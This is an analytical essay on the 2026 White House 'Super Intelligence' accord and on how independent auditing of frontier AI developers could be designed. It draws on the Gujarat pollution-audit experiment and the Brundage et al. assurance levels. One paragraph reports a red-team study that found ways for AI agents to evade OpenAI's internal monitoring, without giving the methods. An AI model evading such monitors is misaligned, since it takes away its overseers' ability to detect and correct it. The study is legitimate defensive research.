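On 29 September, during OpenAI's second pause, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's new name for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon made the 2023 commitments but did not sign the accord.

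*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four layers of control. These had no dates at first. The companies agreed on some dates when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | Its job | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
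| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls from outside | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
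| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed | A first review by 31 January 2027 |

The last deadline is less firm than the others. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting by then. The order of the dates is also odd, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards that the auditors will presumably check. The board committees may also meet to review compliance before those standards take effect.

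The accord is better designed than the 2023 commitments, which had no layer of checking. It addresses the break-ins directly, and its second and fourth layers would fill gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks. But it sets no penalties, and it does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit (2026) points out. The companies could decide both questions themselves. They agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, and Hindustan Times notes that the text allows for making the measures law later.

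Like Responsible Care after 2005, the accord has an outside check but no penalty for members who fail it. It might work better than Responsible Care for two reasons. It has six signatories instead of well over a hundred, so a laggard is easier to spot. A public promise can also have legal consequences even if it isn't law, since California's case against OpenAI rests partly on what the company told the public about its testing. A developer that announced an audit and then ignored the findings would give prosecutors a similar case if they learned what the findings were.

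### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In a large experiment, researchers have tested the question the accord leaves open. The Indian state of Gujarat makes highly polluting plants submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor could work for the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. Even so, a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to take the measurements.

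Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator to change these arrangements for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). For two years, those plants had to use an auditor assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers from an independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

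Under the old system, 29 percent of the readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut the rate of false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the change. Pollution also fell, most at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

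The researchers introduced all four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The success also depended partly on the regulator's power to close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. Without that power, honest reports might have changed nothing. The accord has neither the new incentives nor a regulator with such power to back them.

An AI version could start by having the signatories pay into a common fund and an outside body assign an auditor to each of them. Repeat checks would need more adaptation. In Gujarat, an auditor who falsified ten readings had only about an 11 percent chance of escaping every repeat visit. If 20 percent of AI audits were rechecked, an auditor that wrote one report a year would escape in four years out of five, so a second team would have to repeat some part of nearly every audit. That team would also need a settled method of measurement,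 which AI evaluators still lack.

The most detailed plan for such audits came out eight months before the accord. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal models, its security and how it makes decisions about safety. They define four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system.
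- Level 2 gives the auditor more confidential information and covers risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 would require the auditor to take less and less on trust. At level 4 it could rule out significant deception by the company.

Nobody can yet audit at the two highest levels, so even the most independent auditors that companies hire this month will have to trust their clients to some degree. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each conclusion to expire when the conditions it depends on change. A yearly report to a board committee could be out of date for most of the year.

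To keep auditors independent, Brundage and his co-authors would standardise contracts so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor, impose a waiting period on people who move between developers and auditors, and make auditors disclose their financial ties. A body modelled on the one that oversees American accountants would supervise the auditors. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having developers pay their auditors, but do not make one a condition. The Gujarat results suggest that changing who pays should come first, because disclosure and time limits resemble the safeguards that had already failed there. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or might sell audits, so they have an interest in demand for audits. AP reports that Brundage's institute, AVERI, supports compulsory audits for every frontier developer.

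### Auditors and the people who talk to them

METR's recent work shows how much an outside team can achieve with good access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid detection, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the work began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

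A second METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, used internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to rely largely on METR's word for the central finding.

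Outside evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

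The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. To judge fairly, we would need to know what the researchers shared and what METR was entitled to see, and neither is clear from the public statements. Whoever was right, other employees may become more careful about what they tell an auditor.

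A contract could reduce that risk by letting named staff answer any question from the auditor and binding the auditor to secrecy. SB 53 protects safety staff who report to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to a private auditor.
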